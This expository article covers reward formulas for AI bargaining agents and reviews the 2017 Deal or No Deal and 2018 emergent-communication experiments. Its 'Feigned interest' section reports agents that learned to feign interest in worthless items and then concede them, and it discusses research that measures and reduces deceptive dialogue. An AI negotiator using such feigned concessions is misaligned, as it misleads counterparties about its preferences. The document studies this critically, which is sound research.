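# Reward design for bargaining agents: joint surplus and the interests of the party represented

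## What a bargaining agent can be rewarded for

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates for a person or organisation, called its principal. The other side, human or program, is the counterparty. Researchers have had bargaining agents haggle over the price of second-hand goods, divide a pool of objects and settle contracts with ten terms at once. Recent agents are language models that bargain in ordinary sentences.

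Training a bargaining agent requires a reward, a number for the agent to maximize. The reward can be the principal's own gain, the total gain of both sides, or some compromise between the two, and the choice can leave the principal with a much worse deal. Economists worked out most of the candidate formulas long before anyone trained a program on them, to determine what settlement two rational people would reach or what an arbitrator should recommend. The formulas need almost no change to be used in training.

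### Deals, disagreement and surplus

The standard description of a negotiation comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) and has two parts. The first is the set of feasible deals, each with a pair of numbers, called utilities, for what the deal is worth to each side. The second is the disagreement point, the pair of utilities the sides get if they make no deal. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a deal needs the consent of both sides, while either side can bring about disagreement alone.

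In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) designed a task in which two negotiators split a handful of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, the whole pool is worth 10 to each of them, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. For example, the pool might contain one book, two hats and three balls. Party A values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Party B values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1.

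There are 24 ways to divide this pool, and most of them waste something. Any deal that leaves A holding a ball takes a point from B and gives A nothing for it. If A takes both hats and B takes the rest, the result is 6 for A and 4 for B, and both would do better if A had the book and one hat. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal makes one side better off without making the other worse off. Four deals pass:

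| A gets | B gets | Worth to A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | (0, 10) | 10 |
| book | two hats, three balls | (4, 9) | 13 |
| book, one hat | one hat, three balls | (7, 6) | 13 |
| book, two hats | three balls | (10, 3) | 13 |

A party's surplus is how much more it gains from a deal than from no deal, and the joint surplus is the sum of the two parties' surpluses. Since no deal is worth 0 to both parties here, the last column is also the joint surplus.

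A party may have alternatives to a deal, such as another buyer, another job offer or a different supplier. The best of these is its outside option, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). A deal is individually rational for a party if it leaves that party at least as well off as its outside option. In the simplest models the outside option and the disagreement point are the same number, because a party whose talks fail takes its best alternative. They differ when the disagreement point is set incorrectly, for instance when a training environment records 0 for "no deal" although the principal could have got 5 elsewhere.

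### How a reward shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next move given what has happened so far. The agent plays out a negotiation, and the training program then computes a number, the reward. Lewis and colleagues compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. Their method made the agent's moves more probable after an above-average reward and less probable after a below-average one, giving the most weight to moves near the end. Over thousands of negotiations, the policy comes to favour whatever conduct has preceded high rewards. Fairness, honesty and the counterparty's welfare affect what the agent learns only to the extent that they change the reward.

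Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) note in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends directly on how their reward functions are set up. The setting is cooperative if all agents receive the same reward and competitive if one agent's win is another's loss. Bargaining is a mixed case, but a trainer who rewards both negotiators for the joint surplus makes it cooperative.

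The formulas below rank deals, but training optimizes the average result across all negotiations, including those that end without a deal. Suppose B would accept (10, 3) six times in ten and (7, 6) nine times in ten, and A scores 0 if there is no deal. An agent rewarded only for A's score then earns 6.0 on average by insisting on (10, 3) and 6.3 by proposing (7, 6). Rewarding only A's score can therefore produce moderate demands if the counterparty is ready to walk away, and greedy ones if it is not.

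### Own payoff

A's gain from a deal, R_A, is what the deal is worth to A minus what A gets with no deal. R_B is the same for B. The simplest objective for A's agent is the own-payoff reward, R_A alone.

An own-payoff reward is easy to justify because the agent works for A, B has its own representative or can speak for itself, and the trainer needs to know only A's values. In the item example, the reward is highest when A gets the book and both hats, which is the deal (10, 3). It is equally high if A also keeps the three balls, which A doesn't value, and B gets nothing. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to be generous, even when generosity wouldn't lower A's payoff, except that B may refuse the deal.

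Developers in 2026 also train negotiators by rewarding them for their own side's outcome. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains a seller to bargain with a fixed buyer model over contracts of seven to ten terms. The seller's reward is its own normalised utility if a deal closes and a fixed penalty if none does, with small deductions for malformed turns and for prolonging the negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes two variants. For price haggling, the reward is the share of the range between a target price and a listing price that the agent's side captures. For tasks with several issues, the reward measures the agent's utility against a reference agreement for that scenario, because the same raw score can be a strong result when the parties' preferences conflict and a weak one when they are mostly compatible.

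### Adding the gains

The joint-surplus reward is R_A + R_B. Philosophers call this idea utilitarianism, and *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces it to Jeremy Bentham. In a negotiation, it also has the practical advantage of rewarding the agents for finding out who wants what. The book is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, so the total is higher if A gets it. B values the balls more than A does, so they should go to B.

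Once the parties have made those trades, dividing the hats differently doesn't change the reward, because a hat is worth 3 to either side. The deals (4, 9), (7, 6) and (10, 3) all total 13, so an agent trained on the sum has no reason to prefer one over another, even though A gets 4 from the first and 10 from the last.

When the parties can transfer money, a joint-surplus reward does not depend at all on how they split the gains. Suppose a good costs the seller 60 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so the total is 40 whatever p is. The reward therefore depends only on whether the trade happens. It would correctly discourage a sale to a buyer who valued the good at 50, since the total would then be −10, but it carries no information about the price, which is what most people hire a negotiator for. Rachmilevitch states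 the general result that when the parties share a transferable unit such as money, maximising the sum of their gains is equivalent to Pareto efficiency.

The sum is still 40 at a price of 150, where the buyer loses 50, and at a price of 20, where the seller loses 40. Kıbrıs explains that the deal that maximises the total does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can violate individual rationality. If A has an outside option worth 5 in the item example, the deal (4, 9) leaves A worse off than walking away, yet its total is still 13, the same as the other two deals. Subtracting the 5 from A's side does not help, because it lowers the joint surplus of all three deals from 13 to 8. Kıbrıs mentions the remedy of maximising the sum only over deals that both parties prefer to no deal. That removes (4, 9) and leaves the agent indifferent between the other two.

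A trainer who wants a reward between own payoff and joint surplus can use a weighted sum of the two parties' gains, aR_A + bR_B. Setting b to 0 gives the own-payoff reward, and setting a equal to b rewards the joint surplus. Rădulescu and colleagues call combining several objectives into one number "scalarisation", and warn that the people whose interests are at stake often cannot say in advance how they would trade one objective against another.

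In both examples, changing the weights either leaves the outcome the same or shifts it abruptly. In the price example, each extra unit of price changes the seller's weighted reward by a − b. If a is even slightly larger than b, the best price is the highest the buyer will accept, as under the own-payoff reward. In the item example, (7, 6) lies midway between (4, 9) and (10, 3), so its weighted score is always the average of theirs and never higher than both. A weighting of 51 to 49 in A's favour gives A both hats. How much larger one weight is matters only for things the parties value differently. Any positive weight on B's gain gives B the balls, and A keeps the book until B's weight is more than four times A's. A small weight on the counterparty's gain therefore removes pure waste without reducing the principal's payoff, which is a better argument for it than any appeal to balance.

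### Multiplying the gains

Nash's rule selects the deal with the largest product of gains, R_A × R_B. For the three deals with a total of 13, the products are 36, 42 and 30, so the rule selects (7, 6). In the price example, (p − 60)(100 − p) is largest at p = 80, where each side gains 20. Nash concluded more generally that where money serves both sides as a measure of utility, each bargainer should get the same profit.

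He did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that a sensible settlement should meet and showed that only one rule meets all of them:

- Efficiency. If some other deal would give both sides more, the deal is not the solution.
- Symmetry. If the set of possible gains looks the same when the two sides change places, both gain the same amount. For Nash this expressed equal bargaining skill.
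- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would settle on a certain deal, and some of the deals they passed over then drop out, they should still settle on it.
- Scale invariance. Multiplying one side's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference to which deal is the solution. Nash built this into his definition of utility and did not list it separately; later authors count it as the fourth axiom.

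Nash's proof allows lotteries over deals, such as a coin toss for the last hat. It rescales both sides' units so that the deal with the largest product is worth (1, 1). No deal can then have a total above 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. All the feasible deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge along the line where the total is 2. If every deal in that square were available, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution. Restricting the square to the feasible deals removes only options that the parties had not chosen, so by independence (1, 1) remains the solution.

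The proof also ties the product to the sum. In the rescaled units the Nash deal has the highest total as well as equal gains. To reward the product is in effect to reward the sum at a particular exchange rate between A's units and B's, one that depends on which deals are on the table. (With lotteries allowed, the item example ends at 6.5 each: A's second item is a hat with probability five-sixths. Among plain deals (7, 6) is the best.)

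Maximizing the product of the two parties' gains can give up some joint surplus, as it does in Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. In Nash's table, the ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. The total is also 18 if Bill gives up only the book and takes all four of Jack's objects, but then Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. An agent trained only on the total would have no reason to avoid this trade.

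When one side has more bargaining power, economists raise the two sides' gains to different powers before multiplying them. Kıbrıs defines these exponents, or weights, as positive fractions that add up to 1. If the seller's weight is w, the price is 60 + 40w, so it rises steadily with the weight and reaches 90 at a weight of 0.75. In the item example, the middle deal is best for any weight on A between about 0.42 and 0.66, whereas no weighted sum makes it the only best deal.

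Code that computes the Nash product has to exclude deals that are not individually rational, since two losses multiply to a positive number. The product also depends on the disagreement point. Subtracting A's outside option of 5 changes the gains to (−1, 9), (2, 6) and (5, 3). The first deal is excluded, the products of the others are 12 and 15, and the choice moves to the third deal, (10, 3). Under the Nash product, a good alternative therefore gets A a better deal, as most people expect.

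Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, treat the Nash solution and individual rationality as the core requirements for a trustworthy negotiating agent. Their system proposes a pair of payoffs, and a correction term steers the proposal away from individually irrational outcomes and towards the largest product of the two parties' gains. Every payoff pair it generated was individually rational. By their measure of efficiency, it reached 99 per cent of the ideal on synthetic problems, 89 per cent on the *Deal or No Deal* data and only 54 per cent on a set of human negotiations over camping supplies. Their abstract describes the Nash solution as maximising joint surplus, which is a common imprecision, because the solution maximises the product of the parties' gains and joint surplus is their sum.

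### Equal gains and equal shares of what was possible

The maximin or egalitarian rule rewards the smaller of the two gains, min(R_A, R_B), to protect whoever comes off worst. The economist Saglam credits the philosopher John Rawls with recommending it in 1971 and Ehud Kalai with working out its axioms in 1977. In the item example the smaller gains are 4, 6 and 3, so the rule agrees with Nash on (7, 6), and in the price example it also gives 80. The two rules differ on Bill and Jack's barter, where maximin with whole objects gives Bill 8 and Jack 6, a total of 14 out of an available 18. The reward also does not rise when only the better-off side gains, so an agent trained on it may leave some of that side's surplus uncollected.

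In return, the rule guarantees that nobody loses when the set of possible deals grows. Nash's rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the only deals are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5) to A and B. Nash's rule picks the last because it has the highest product. If a fourth deal worth (10, 7) is added, its product is 70 against 56.25, so Nash's rule picks it instead. B's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7, although the parties have more deals to choose from and the most B could get is still 10.

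Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms and derived a different rule. As Kıbrıs explains, they objected to the independence condition and replaced it with a monotonicity condition, under which a party should not end up with less if new deals appear and the other side's maximum gain is unchanged. A side's maximum gain is the most it could gain in any deal the other would still accept, and the rule equalises the fraction of this maximum that each side obtains. As a reward, the formula is min(R_A / M_A, R_B / M_B), where M_A and M_B are the maximum gains. In the case just described, with lotteries allowed, the new deal raises both parties to about 7.7. In the item example, each party's maximum gain is 10, so the smaller of the two fractions is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 in the three deals, and the choice is again (7, 6).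 The price is again 80.

There are respectable arguments for all of these rules, so different developers may choose different ones, and their agents may then fail to agree. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a game with two possible agreements, one worth (4, 1) and the other (2, 2), in which both players get nothing if each goes for a different one. The first agreement is better by the sum and the second by maximin, while the Nash product is highest if the players toss a coin between them, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If an agent trained on the sum meets one trained on maximin and each insists on its preferred agreement, both get nothing, which is worse than either agreement by all three measures. The paper also considers a welfare function that penalises unequal payoffs, a form of inequity aversion.

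The choice of rule is about whose gains should count, and how, since difficulty of learning gives little reason to prefer one rule to another. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares the product, the average and the minimum as objectives for a model trained on several groups' preferences, and finds that the error shrinks with more data at the same rate under all three.

### Whose units

Anyone who adds A's gain to B's has to decide that a point for A is worth a point for B. If we double all of B's values in the item example, the book is worth 2 to B, a hat 6 and a ball 2, but B's preferences haven't changed. The totals of the three deals are now 22, 19 and 16, so maximizing the sum gives B both hats. The products are 72, 84 and 60, so the Nash choice is still one hat each. The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between two people's satisfactions, and here a weight of 2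 on A and 1 on B restores the tie, at 26 for each deal.

Maximin also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction. If B's values are three times as large, the deals are worth (4, 27), (7, 18) and (10, 9). The smaller gain is highest in the last deal, so A gets both hats. A party with larger numbers tends to get more goods under the sum and fewer under maximin, so a principal who can choose what numbers to report has an interest in knowing which rule applies.

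| Objective | Reward for a deal | Item example | B's values tripled | A has an outside option of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (A) | R_A | (10, 3) | A gets both hats | (10, 3) |
| Joint surplus | R_A + R_B | three-way tie | B gets both hats | still a three-way tie |
| Nash product | R_A × R_B | (7, 6) | one hat each | (10, 3) |
| Maximin | min(R_A, R_B) | (7, 6) | A gets both hats | (10, 3) |
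| Kalai-Smorodinsky | min(R_A / M_A, R_B / M_B) | (7, 6) | one hat each | (10, 3) |

Rachmilevitch describes a split at the core of bargaining theory over whether utilities can be compared between people. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules they cannot, so comparing A's 7 with B's 6 is meaningless. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require such comparisons, which are most natural when utility represents willingness to pay on a common scale. The own-payoff reward requires no comparison because it depends only on the payoff of the party the agent represents.

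Training environments usually set a common scale for the two parties' payoffs by convention. In the task of Lewis and colleagues, the whole pool is worth 10 to each player, so adding their scores looks harmless. In the price example, money provides the common scale. An agent that negotiates a divorce or a job offer has no such convention. Its developer also lacks access to the counterparty's values, which are private outside a simulation. In a simulation, the trainer writes down both parties' values and can compute any reward in the table, even when each agent sees only its own side. The own-payoff reward is the only one that a developer can compute from what the principal knows.

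## Rewarding an agent for its own score: the Deal or No Deal experiment of 2017

The item-division game in the first section comes from an experiment at Facebook's AI research laboratory. Lewis and colleagues trained agents on the own-payoff reward, using the agent's points as its gain, then had them bargain with people. The agent that bargained hardest got much better deals than one that only imitated people, but so many of its human partners walked away that its average score did not improve.

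The researchers first collected 5,808 human dialogues through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each dialogue, two players bargained over a pool of five to seven items. Some items were worth something to both players, so they could not both score the full 10 points. The players exchanged typed messages, then separately recorded the division they thought they had agreed on. Conflicting records counted as a failure to agree, and after ten turns the players could also stop without a deal. Pairs of people agreed 80.1 per cent of the time and averaged 6.0 points each, and 76.9 per cent of their deals were Pareto-efficient.

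### Imitation, reward and planning ahead

Training began with imitation. A neural network received the number of items of each type and their value to one player. It learned to predict the dialogue word by word, including the other player's lines, and then the final division. The resulting agent wrote fluent English, mostly by reusing sentences from the human dialogues, but Lewis and colleagues found it too willing to compromise.

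They then made two copies of this imitation agent and kept one fixed as a practice partner. The other negotiated with it in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each conversation, the training program adjusted the learning copy according to that copy's own score, using the method described in the first section.

The last addition, called rollouts, changes how an agent chooses its next message and needs no further training. The agent drafts ten messages. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, producing both sides' lines itself, then sends the draft with the highest average score for its own side. How well rollouts work therefore depends on how accurately the network predicts a partner's replies.

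Rollouts work with either the imitation agent or the reward-trained one, so there were four agents to compare. Lewis and colleagues tested them on new pools and values, first against the imitation agent and then against Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their partners were human.

### What the agents scored

In the table, the agent's score comes first and its partner's second. The overall average counts a failed negotiation as 0 for both sides.

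| Agent | Partner | Overall average | Average in agreed deals | Agreement | Pareto-efficient deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation agent | 5.4 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | Imitation agent | 7.1 to 4.2 | 7.9 to 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | Imitation agent | 7.3 to 5.1 | 7.9 to 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Both | Imitation agent | 8.3 to 4.2 | 8.8 to 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
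| Imitation | People | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reward training | People | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | People | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both | People | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Both methods helped against the imitation agent, and the agent that combined them scored almost twice as much as its partner. Against people, the combined agent scored 8.0 in agreed deals, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, but it reached agreement in only 57.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 76.5 per cent. Its average score over all negotiations was therefore 4.6, slightly below the imitation agent's 4.7, so a principal would have gained nothing from the change. The average for its human partners fell much further, from 5.8 to 4.2, which reduced the combined score of the two sides from 10.5 to 8.8.

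The deals that the combined agent did close were good ones. They were worth 15.1 points to the two sides together, compared with 13.8 for the imitation agent's deals, and more of them were Pareto-efficient. So the whole loss came from negotiations that ended with nothing. (Some of the improvement may be a selection effect, since an agent that holds out for a high score will close deals mainly where the pool allows both sides to do well.)

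Rollouts alone gave the agent its best average against people, 5.2, with hardly any loss to the partner. Reward training alone gave the worst, 4.3, and adding it to rollouts lowered their average to 4.6. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless concluded that pursuing the agent's goals beat imitation in dialogues with people too. This is true of the scores in agreed deals, but only rollouts without reward training gave a higher overall average than imitation. Facebook announced that its best agent matched human negotiators, because it got better deals about as often as worse ones. That compares the agent with the people it bargained against, whose scores its own conduct had lowered. People paired with other people averaged 6.0.

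### Practising against a compliant partner

The practice partner agreed more often with greedier opponents. It reached agreement 87.9 per cent of the time with another imitation agent and 94.4 per cent of the time with the combined agent, even though the combined agent left it only 4.2 points on average. The learning agent therefore got little evidence that a harsh demand could lose it the deal.

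Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace this to the human dialogues. About 80 per cent of them end in agreement, so a network that imitates them learns to agree almost regardless of the terms. In one of their sample dialogues, the imitation agent values the only hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. It accepts a division that gives it only the books, so it scores 0 while the reward-trained agent scores 8.

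In the first section's example, proposing (7, 6) scored slightly higher on average for A's agent than insisting on (10, 3), because the counterparty was more likely to refuse the harsher deal. If a practice partner accepts both deals nine times in ten, insisting averages 9.0 and the moderate proposal still averages 6.3, so training favours insisting. An agent that has learned to insist then scores worse against people who refuse more often.

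Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means the agent learns something that works only under its training conditions. The reward was reasonable, since it measured what a principal would care about and gave zero for a failed negotiation. But too few practice conversations failed for that zero to have much influence. A developer who looked only at results against the practice partner would have seen every number improve.

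Some of the agents' habits also worked better on the imitation agent they practised against than on people. The agents that pursued their own score often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, and the combined agent sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the combined agent had picked up a pattern in the human dialogues, where such words usually come near the end and are rarely followed by more bargaining. Human partners found this frustrating, and many preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent who would not compromise. An early outside assessment, *The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game* (2017), concluded that moving from simulated to real users is difficult even when the simulated user has learned from human data.

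### Feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their agents learned a form of deception, in which an agent would ask for an item worth nothing to it and later give it up as if making a concession. In their example, the pool holds four books, two hats and a ball, and the agent values only the hats, at 5 each. It first offers the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses, writing that the ball won't give them anything, though it is worth 2 to them. The agent then asks for only the hats, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 and the person scores 6.

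The researchers concluded from such cases that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They pointed out that deceit requires hypothesizing about what someone else believes, and that children learn it relatively late. Facebook's announcement describes the tactic as something the bot discovered, and the survey *AI Deception* (2023) refers to the AI's "deceptive plan".

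The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Lewis and colleagues mention "numerous cases" but give no count, and they do not report how often the plain imitation agent did the same thing. The agent in the example also need not have any idea of the person's beliefs. An agent rewarded for its own payoff loses nothing by demanding items it does not value, as long as the partner keeps talking. If it opens by asking for nearly everything and then retreats to what it values, it will produce the same dialogue. The reward does encourage such tactics, though. The researchers observed that people in their data were generally honest, so an imitation agent is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, while an agent that selects messages by expected score will send one if that raises its expected score.

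The final deal in this example would have satisfied every objective in the first section. No other division gives the agent more or has a higher total, Nash product or minimum gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects this deal. A reward computed only from the final deal, including a joint-surplus reward, therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid the tactic. A trainer who wants to discourage the tactic has to score the messages as well.

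Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried this on another task, in which a seller's agent persuades a buyer to view a house. They measured how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs were after the conversation, and trained a language model to reduce that figure. It fell from 0.42 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent's task score also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. They also measured deception in the item-division game, without this training. On the same measure, models were less deceptive in this game than in the other three tasks, and telling them to maximise their utility made them less misleading. But a language model acting as judge labelled a larger share of messages deceptive in this game than in any of the others, so the ranking depends on how one defines deception.

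### Why only one agent learned

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because their agents' messages diverged from human language when both sides learned at once, which researchers call language drift. The words affect the reward only through the division the agents record at the end, so if both agents are changing, a phrase can gradually take on a new meaning for the pair and still earn them a good score. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes the same process in other tasks, where a speaker and a listener that learn together develop habits peculiar to that pair. A fixed partner that has learned only from human dialogues limits this drift, because it responds reliably only to messages that resemble those dialogues.

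As a further precaution, the researchers followed every four reward updates with one update on the human dialogues, but some drift remained. The reward-trained agent was slightly worse than the imitation agent at predicting what people wrote, although Lewis and colleagues note that this may partly reflect different choices about what to say.

The researchers adjusted the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and a private language was no use for that (Fortune, 2026). The press reported instead that robots had invented a secret language, forcing Facebook to shut them down.

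Rewarding an agent for natural-sounding sentences does not by itself prevent drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that in a translation game this reward helped with syntax but did not preserve the meaning of the words. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) divides the agent for the item-division game into two parts. One part of the network chooses a message type from a set it has learned, and the other puts that choice into words. Reward training changes only the first part. The agent's scores rose while its language stayed close to the human dialogues, and it repeated a message in 1 per cent of dialogues, compared with 12 per cent for an agent trained as in the Deal or No Deal experiment. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) separates strategy from wording for the same reason.

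Drift is still a concern with current language models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, consider models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only for correct answers. They prove that such a reward sets no limit on how far the model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of examples does. The proof does not predict how much drift will occur in practice.

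### Later tests with people

Rewarding the agent for its own payoff left its average score roughly flat in 2017, but raised it in later work. When Yarats and Lewis ran new tests with people, a carefully tuned network of the 2017 type averaged 5.30 after imitation alone, 6.01 with reward training and 6.99 with rollouts. People paired with people averaged 6.64. The results do not include the partners' scores, so it is unclear whether the agent's gains came at their expense. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the original reward training, about 20 per cent of negotiations with people ended without a deal, compared with 33 per cent in 2017.

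A more basic objection is that the 2017 agents were small recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. They summarized the dialogue in 128 numbers and had learned English only from the game's dialogues. Developers have since trained much larger language models on the same kind of reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, trains a buyer's agent this way. A larger model might better anticipate when a person will walk away.

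In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested the item-division game with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The model played against a copy of itself, and after each round of 500 games the researchers trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores. The dialogues stayed readable even though both sides changed together, but they became shorter and less varied. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the language to drift, or that better language models resist drift. The share of messages containing lies about values, impossible divisions or contradictions of an earlier agreement fell from 27 to 6 per cent. Demanding a worthless item fits none of these categories, so the count could miss the tactic reported in 2017.

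The model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 with training, mainly because it learned to reach agreement more often. The share of its games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. Among games that ended in a deal, its score against people did not improve. After training, it still reached agreement far more often with a copy of itself, in 96.4 per cent of games.

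Liao and colleagues also started from a more competent model, which they had first trained on example games played by GPT-4. Over three rounds of self-play, it scored 5.5, 5.8 and 5.6 against its own copy, and 4.7, 5.8 and 3.6 against people. This was a single training run, but the last round shows the same problem as in 2017. The agent became much worse at bargaining with people while its score against its practice partner hardly changed.

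## Rewarding both agents for the total: the item-division experiment of 2018

Lewis and colleagues rewarded their agents only for their own scores. A year later, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, compared that reward with the joint-surplus reward in a similar game. Pairs rewarded for the total came close to the largest total available and learned to communicate their preferences to each other, which pairs rewarded for their own scores did not. But the researchers reported only the total for the jointly rewarded pairs, not what each side received, and in this game the largest total often leaves one side with nothing.

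### The game

Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. For each agent separately, the program draws a random value between 0 and 10 points for a piece of each type, and neither agent sees the other's values. Each agent in turn proposes how many pieces of each type it would keep. Either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

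These agents had no human dialogues to imitate. They could communicate through two channels, which the researchers opened or closed. The proposal channel showed an agent's proposed division to its partner, and the proposal was binding because the items were divided that way if the partner accepted. The symbol channel carried strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven initially meaningless symbols. These messages didn't commit the sender to anything, and the partner couldn't check them. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals, but each had to accept or refuse the other's without seeing it.

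Cao and colleagues first set the limit at ten turns. The agent that moved first could wait until turn nine and demand nearly everything, leaving its partner one turn to accept or get nothing. Selfish pairs that could see proposals used 9.99 turns on average under this rule. To remove the advantage, the researchers drew a new limit between four and ten turns for each game.

A selfish agent's reward was its own points, R_A or R_B. Two "prosocial" agents each received R_A + R_B, the equal-weights case of the weighted sum in the first section. To compare results across games, the researchers divided the pair's total by the highest possible total, which is reached when every piece goes to the agent that values it more. In the first section's example the highest total is 13, so the deals (4, 9), (7, 6) and (10, 3) all score 1. Giving everything to B scores 10/13, or 0.77.

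### What the pairs scored

The table gives the average share of the best total, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Communication | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 (3.0) | 0.95 (2.3) |
| Symbols only | 0.75 (5.4) | 0.99 (3.7) |
| Proposals and symbols | 0.87 (3.4) | 0.92 (3.0) |

When selfish agents could see each other's proposals, each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it, and the two shares were roughly equal. In one game that Cao and colleagues report, the agents started with large demands and came down over four turns to an offer worth 37 to one and 35 to the other, out of a best possible total of 77. When they could exchange only symbols, selfish agents demanded the whole pool on every turn, and which one got it was random. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol.

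Prosocial pairs did best with symbols alone. The second agent described its values, and the first compared them with its own and worked out the division. Cao and colleagues confirmed this by training a separate program to guess the agents' values from their messages. The program guessed 81 per cent of the second agent's values correctly but only 26 per cent of the first agent's, where chance would give 20 per cent. For selfish pairs the figures were 25 and 21 per cent, so their messages revealed almost nothing about their values.

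Showing prosocial agents each other's proposals lowered their score slightly, to 0.93 with proposals alone and 0.92 with both proposals and symbols. Cao and colleagues suspect a training difficulty, since proposals have meaning from the start and agents that can use them may never learn to use the symbols. When the agents always had ten turns, prosocial pairs scored 0.95 or 0.96 with any form of communication and 0.85 with none.

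### Why a shared reward favours honesty

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages like these symbols, which are free to send and don't bind the sender. Whether such messages convey anything depends on what the sender gains from being believed.

In the first section's example, suppose B's agent describes B's values and A's agent then chooses the division. The book is worth 4 points to A and 1 to B. If B's agent claims the book is worth 6 to B, and A's agent gives B the book, B gains one point and A loses four. B's agent gains from this lie if it is rewarded for B's score. The lie lowers the total by three points, however, so an agent rewarded for the total does best to tell the truth.

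If A's agent is selfish too, it can also use an honest account of B's values against B, by working out how little B will accept. Speakers usually end up exaggerating, listeners stop paying attention, and speakers then have no reason to send one message over another. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs it with a familiar result in machine learning, in which agents ignore their communication channel.

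The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. An adviser sees a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and a listener then chooses an action y. The listener wants y to equal x, while the adviser wants it to equal x + b, so b measures the conflict between them. If b is 0, the adviser should report x. If b is 0.1, exact reporting fails, because the adviser would add a little to each report and the listener would learn to subtract it.

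The adviser can still have reason to tell the truth when its message is vaguer. If it reports only whether x is below or above 0.3, the listener's best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser that sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it can't gain by misreporting. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower response and above 0.3 the higher one, so it can't gain there either. In general the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, which reaches 0 when b is 0.25. At that value and above, the messages convey nothing.

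Cao and colleagues cite this model to explain why their selfish agents did not communicate. But the model rules out communication only when the conflict is large enough, and two agents that value different items can also gain from a trade.

### How the total was divided

Prosocial pairs that could not communicate still scored 0.95. Cao and colleagues included this setting partly because they suspected that a pair might do "unexpectedly well" even if one agent took every item it valued. They do not report how prosocial pairs split the gains, but the game's rules allow a rough check.

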